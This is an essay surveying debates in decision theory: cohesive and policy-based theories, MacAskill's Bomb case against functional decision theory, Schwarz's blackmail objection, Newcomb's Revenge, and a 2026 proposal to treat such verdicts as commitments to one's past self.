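Arntzenius and colleagues attribute Eve's trouble to her inability to bind herself rather than to her decision theory, because she would be fine if she could. Meacham objects that an Eve who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem. Her inability would be a good defense of her decision theory if no theory could help an Eve who can't bind herself, but a theory that ranks policies can.

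In another of Arntzenius's cases, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox gains $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. An EDT agent prefers the Red Sox after updating on either prediction, because gaining $2 is better than gaining $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. It therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and expects to lose $7 over the ten games. If it had committed beforehand to betting on the Yankees, it would have expected to gain $7. A CDT agent bets on the Yankees throughout without needing to commit, because nothing the predictor tells it bears on the causes of a win.

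Meacham also asks whether a theory is self-recommending, an idea from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A theory passes this test if an agent that used it to choose among all possible ways of deciding would choose to keep using it. EDT fails in transparent Newcomb, where an agent looking ahead would rather be someone who takes one box whatever it sees. CDT fails in the apple case, where an agent would rather be someone who stops at some point. An agent that already follows the policy it would have picked at the start has no wish to change in these cases. But even a good theory can fail the test if, for example, an agent expects to forget how a coin landed and would rather have a rule of always betting on the side that came up.

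Some of Meacham's readers asked why an agent should care what seemed reasonable to its initial self. Meacham replied that this objection is circular if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility with current probabilities. On this view, we should believe a theory because it gives intuitively correct verdicts. The reply is fair, but it implies that a sufficiently unintuitive verdict would count against the theory.

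### The Bomb case

William MacAskill gave such a verdict in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right, and the agent can see the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn what it did.

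According to MacAskill, FDT tells this agent to take Left and burn. To check this, suppose that burning to death is as bad for the agent as losing $1 billion. The answer also depends on something that MacAskill's description leaves open, which Wei Dai pointed out in a comment on the critique: does the simulated agent see a bomb in Left or not? The expected costs of the four policies are approximately:

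| On seeing a bomb | On seeing no bomb | Cost if the simulation sees a bomb | Cost if the simulation sees no bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | $10⁻¹⁵ | $10⁻¹⁵ |
| Left | Right | $100 | $1 billion |
| Right | Left | $100 | $10⁻²² |
| Right | Right | $100 | $100 |

If the simulation sees no bomb, the best policy is the one in the third row, and an updateless agent that sees a bomb takes Right. The objection therefore applies only if the simulation sees a bomb. In that case the best policy is to take Left whatever the agent sees, because the $1 billion loss has a probability of only 10⁻²⁴. But once the agent has seen the bomb, taking Left costs $1 billion and taking Right costs $100.

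The example depends on the tiny error rate. Taking Left is the best policy unless burning is worse than losing about $10²⁶. If the predictor were right only 99% of the time, as in the Newcomb examples, an updateless agent would take Right unless it valued its life at less than $9,900.

This objection is about refusing to update. An agent that ranks policies after updating on the bomb takes Right, but an agent that ranks single actions without updating takes Left, as long as it expects to take Left when there is no bomb.

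MacAskill's general principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, is that an agent that is certain what each act would bring should choose the act that brings the most utility. MacAskill answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything by saying that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

Abram Demski answered that an agent should judge its choice by the prior probabilities that define the problem, under which taking Left almost always saves $100. Someone who complains about the rare disaster is like a gambler who made an excellent bet, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. But the gambler has already lost the money, while the agent in front of the bomb can still take Right and live. Demski's reply works only if the agent should treat its choice as part of the original bet, which is the point in dispute.

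Demski also proposed that whoever states a decision problem should explain how agents come to be in the situation, and that we should judge agents by how they do over that whole process. Agents that take Left almost never see a bomb. MacAskill's description starts after the agent has seen one, so in Demski's view it leaves out nearly all the cases that matter.

MacAskill also objected that an agent relying on its prior would ignore what it had since learned. If it had expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, he argued, it would still choose avocado after tasting both and finding that it preferred hummus. Demski explained that it would choose hummus, because a policy can depend on what the agent has learned. Suppose you are 60% likely to prefer avocado, and a sandwich is worth 1 if it is the kind you prefer and 0 otherwise. Before you taste them, "always avocado" has an expected value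 of 0.6 and "whichever I turn out to like" has an expected value of 1. This is an ordinary problem in which policy selection and action selection agree.

### Good dispositions and irrational acts

A more general way to resist the argument from binding is to accept that the best policy is worth having but deny that this makes every act it leads to rational. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* presents Derek Parfit's version of this reply to Gauthier. It describes a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is sufficiently rational. You would be better off irrational, but that doesn't make irrational acts rational.

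Wolfgang Schwarz applies the same distinction to blackmail in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter future blackmailers. An FDT agent refuses because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this recommendation "insane" because you are already being blackmailed and it is too late to choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

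FDT's defenders usually point out that its followers end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents we compare. Among people facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better. Among everyone who might have faced one, those who would refuse do better, because blackmailers mostly leave them alone. An engineer designing an agent should care about the second comparison, but Schwarz doubts that the engineer's question is the same as the agent's. An engineer also wouldn't always choose FDT, since someone might punish agents for following it. For the world as it is, Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about other people and has enough pride to enjoy bringing down a blackmailer. That agent needs no new decision theory to refuse to pay, because its values already lead it to refuse.

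MacAskill suggests applying expected utility separately to acts, rules, characters and anything else we want to assess. The right act in a prisoner's dilemma may then be to defect, while the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Demski replies that we can also assess "the output of the algorithm on this input" this way, and in the Bomb case the best output is "Left". MacAskill's approach can describe both sides of the dispute, but it doesn't show which assessment an agent should act on.

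In the comments on Schwarz's essay, a reader quotes another defence, by the LessWrong user dxu. Dxu argues that a description of someone facing blackmail doesn't reveal whether that person is real or only a possibility the blackmailer is considering, and that someone who would refuse is probably only a possibility. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical. Most of the other disagreements follow from one about whether it matters how a situation came about. Schwarz thinks this is generally irrelevant to the right choice, while Demski thinks we can't evaluate a choice without knowing it.

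All of this depends more on whether the agent updates on the observation than on whether it chooses among acts or policies. A person who updates on the blackmail and then ranks policies will pay. In another of Schwarz's cases, someone would be miserable as a parent but is glad to exist, and has reason to think that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't have children", they would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having children and being miserable. This conclusion requires them to treat their own existence as still open, and also to accept the counterfactual that their father's choice would vary with their own.

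### Which earlier standpoint?

The policy an agent would have bound itself to depends on when it would have made the commitment. Cooper and colleagues give an example in a footnote to their work on self-locating beliefs. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem bases her prediction on the agent's DNA at birth. At any time after birth, an agent following causal decision theory has no influence on the prediction, so it would bind itself to take both boxes if it could. From a standpoint before birth, where choosing a policy could also influence the DNA, the same theory can favour taking one box.

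Meacham uses a similar case, in which the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born, to show that binding doesn't always make causal agents rich. An evidential agent doesn't need to influence the DNA, because at any time before it learns what is in the box, it regards a policy of one-boxing as evidence that the box is full. Cooper and colleagues avoid the difficulty in this example by using an evidential standard for the best policy.

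An evidential agent still needs a prior. The P₀ in Meacham's formula could be the agent's probabilities at the beginning of its life, but Meacham finds it arbitrary to give those special authority. It could instead be the probabilities the agent ought to have with no evidence, or those an ideal person would start with in its situation. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence-free probabilities are the same for everyone. In another version of the theory, an agent that is unsure what its initial probabilities were averages over the possibilities. It also uses its current utilities, so it isn't tied to values it has abandoned.

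The choice of prior affects what the agent does. If an agent's starting probabilities in transparent Newcomb already include the contents of the box, it has no earlier standpoint from which taking one box looks better, and even Meacham's evidential agent takes both. Demski's f(n) raised the same problem for agents that learn by computing. Demski's standard for the Bomb case uses the prior that defines the problem. This works well for puzzles, where the author supplies a prior, but outside puzzles the agent has to decide which of its past beliefs to set aside. An agent that updates on everything it knows doesn't face this question, so the difficulty is a drawback of refusing to update.

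### Caring about copies and other branches

Perhaps the two sides disagree about what to value rather than what is rational. If the simulation in the Bomb case sees a bomb, an agent that sees one can't tell whether it is the simulation or the real person. A selfish agent could reason that if it is the simulation, it will stop existing as soon as it chooses, so its choice makes no difference to it. If it is real, Left will kill it, so it takes Right. But an agent that cares about the real person, whether or not it is that person, has a reason to take Left, since the simulation's choice of Left would save that person $100.

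Wei Dai makes this point in the same discussion, and adds that UDT can't represent the selfish agent's values. UDT's utility function applies to complete histories of the world, in which nobody is marked as "me". Dai sees little reason to want an artificial agent to have selfish values of this kind. Humans plausibly do have them, and Dai thinks this may explain part of MacAskill's intuition.

Another commenter replied that even the selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening their eyes. Dai accepted this but pointed out that the person could answer, "I made no such commitment, and given what I value, I should take Right." Dai didn't know how to rebut that.

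An agent that cares about the real person may still take Right if it updates on seeing the bomb. If it expects to take Right, the simulation and the real person will both see a bomb, so it thinks it is about equally likely to be either. Taking Left would then be about as likely to kill someone as to save $100, so it takes Right. If it expects to take Left, the real person will almost never see a bomb, so it concludes that it is almost certainly the simulation and takes Left. Whichever action the agent expects to take, it therefore takes. An agent with the same values that doesn't update takes Left.

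Differences in values don't explain every case, either. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an FDT agent cooperates even if it cares only about its own sentence, because it supposes that its twin will make the same choice. FDT differs from CDT here in how it treats counterfactuals. In counterfactual mugging, the other result of the coin flip may never be real for anyone, so an agent that pays would have to care about an outcome that did not happen. The agent pays whether we call this an unusual preference or an unusual view of rationality.

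### The exchange of 2025 and 2026

Debate on this question has recently increased, mostly in blog posts. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT against the Bomb case by appealing to subjunctive dependence, the relation between two systems that compute the same function. If the predictor and the agent have this relation, the agent should expect the prediction to match its choice. Someone who accepts that could still ask why the agent should keep giving weight to the cases without a bomb after it has seen one.

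In June 2026, a philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog argued in a long post that FDT is too vague to give verdicts and that the verdicts people attribute to it are wrong. The vagueness charge is about logical counterfactuals, not policies or updating. MacAskill had made a similar charge with an example of two calculators. One is normal, and the other, from a foreign country, shows a minus sign exactly when the normal one would not. They run the same algorithm if the sign means the opposite there of what it means here, and different algorithms if it means the same. MacAskill concludes that there is no fact about whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm, and so no fact about what FDT recommends.

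*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) leaves that charge to specialists and defends the verdicts by comparing theories only on fair problems. In a fair problem, the agent knows the set-up, including which simulations it might be in, and others respond only to what the agent would do, not to its decision theory.

One apparent counterexample is Newcomb's Revenge. A being called Omicron offers $1,000 and adds $1,000,000 if the agent would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem, which Omicron has simulated. FDT agents are famous for taking one box, so they seem bound to lose. But an agent that knows it might be in Omicron's simulation can rank policies for the two observations it might make:

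| On meeting Omega | On meeting Omicron | Total |
|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | $0 |
| two boxes | one box | $1,000,000 |
| one box | two boxes | $1,000 |
| two boxes | two boxes | $1,001,000 |

An FDT agent chooses the last policy and gets all the money. To make it lose, Omicron would have to convince the simulated agent that it was facing a real Newcomb problem. If we allow that kind of deception, we should also allow the reverse problem, Newcomb's Apology, in which the million goes to agents that would take one box. An FDT agent then gets $1,001,000 and a CDT agent $1,000, the reverse of what they get in the Revenge with deception. Problems that punish agents for their theory can be reversed in the same way. On this defence, these cases cancel out, leaving the fair problems, in which FDT does at least as well as its rivals.

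A problem and its reverse cancel out only if we give them equal weight, which is reasonable for invented demons but could be false in a particular environment. A commenter also objected to the definition of fairness, since a causal theorist could say that Newcomb's problem punishes people for choosing the more useful act. The whole defence also relies on comparing theories by their average results, and Schwarz and MacAskill can accept those averages and still deny that they determine which act is rational. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, from an earlier round of the dispute, says bluntly that everyone agrees one-boxers are better off on average, but that decision theory isn't about what kind of agent to be.

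The defence is more persuasive about ordinary life. Employers hire people they expect to work hard without supervision, and the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker rescues people she expects to pay. Someone who can be relied on to keep an unenforced promise gets offers that others don't. However, one commenter doubted that FDT would recommend paying a human driver, who judges by facial expressions and doesn't run anything like the passenger's algorithm. That doubt is about FDT's counterfactual. A passenger who instead conditioned on their own policy would have reason to pay if that policy correlated strongly enough with the driver's judgement.

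### Keeping faith with one's past self

A proposal from July 2026 keeps the verdicts but assigns them to "commitment theory" rather than decision theory. Everyone can agree that committing in advance to refuse blackmail or pay the driver is useful. So an agent should make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. When it later pays the driver, it can admit that paying is irrational as a separate act. It pays out of loyalty to its past self, as someone might get up early because they resolved to the night before.

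This makes the Bomb case easier to understand. The agent is keeping a commitment that was worth making but, through terrible luck, turned out badly. It doesn't have to believe that burning is good for it, or that its choice can change what is already in the box. The proposal also distinguishes a good disposition from a rational act, so much of Schwarz's and MacAskill's criticism doesn't apply to it.

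It may cover fewer cases than Meacham's theory. A cohesive agent does what it would have bound itself to do, even if it never considered the matter. A person who has never made the general commitment has no past resolution to be loyal to, and is in the position of Dai's selfish agent. People may also be unable to precommit by an act of will, as a commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues. We may resolve today to wash the dishes tomorrow, but tomorrow we still have to decide whether to do it, and by then the resolution is only advice from an earlier self. People do keep some resolutions, so this is partly an empirical question, and an agent that can rewrite its own code might find precommitting easier.

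The commitment is a policy, and an agent could adopt one without ever ignoring what it has learned. In Satan's apple, Eve could resolve to stop after 100 pieces, and nothing she saw later would count against stopping. The commitment conflicts with updating only when the agent learns something that makes keeping it a loss, as in the Bomb case. The agent then has to decide whether the fact that it would once have wanted to make this choice is still a reason to make it.
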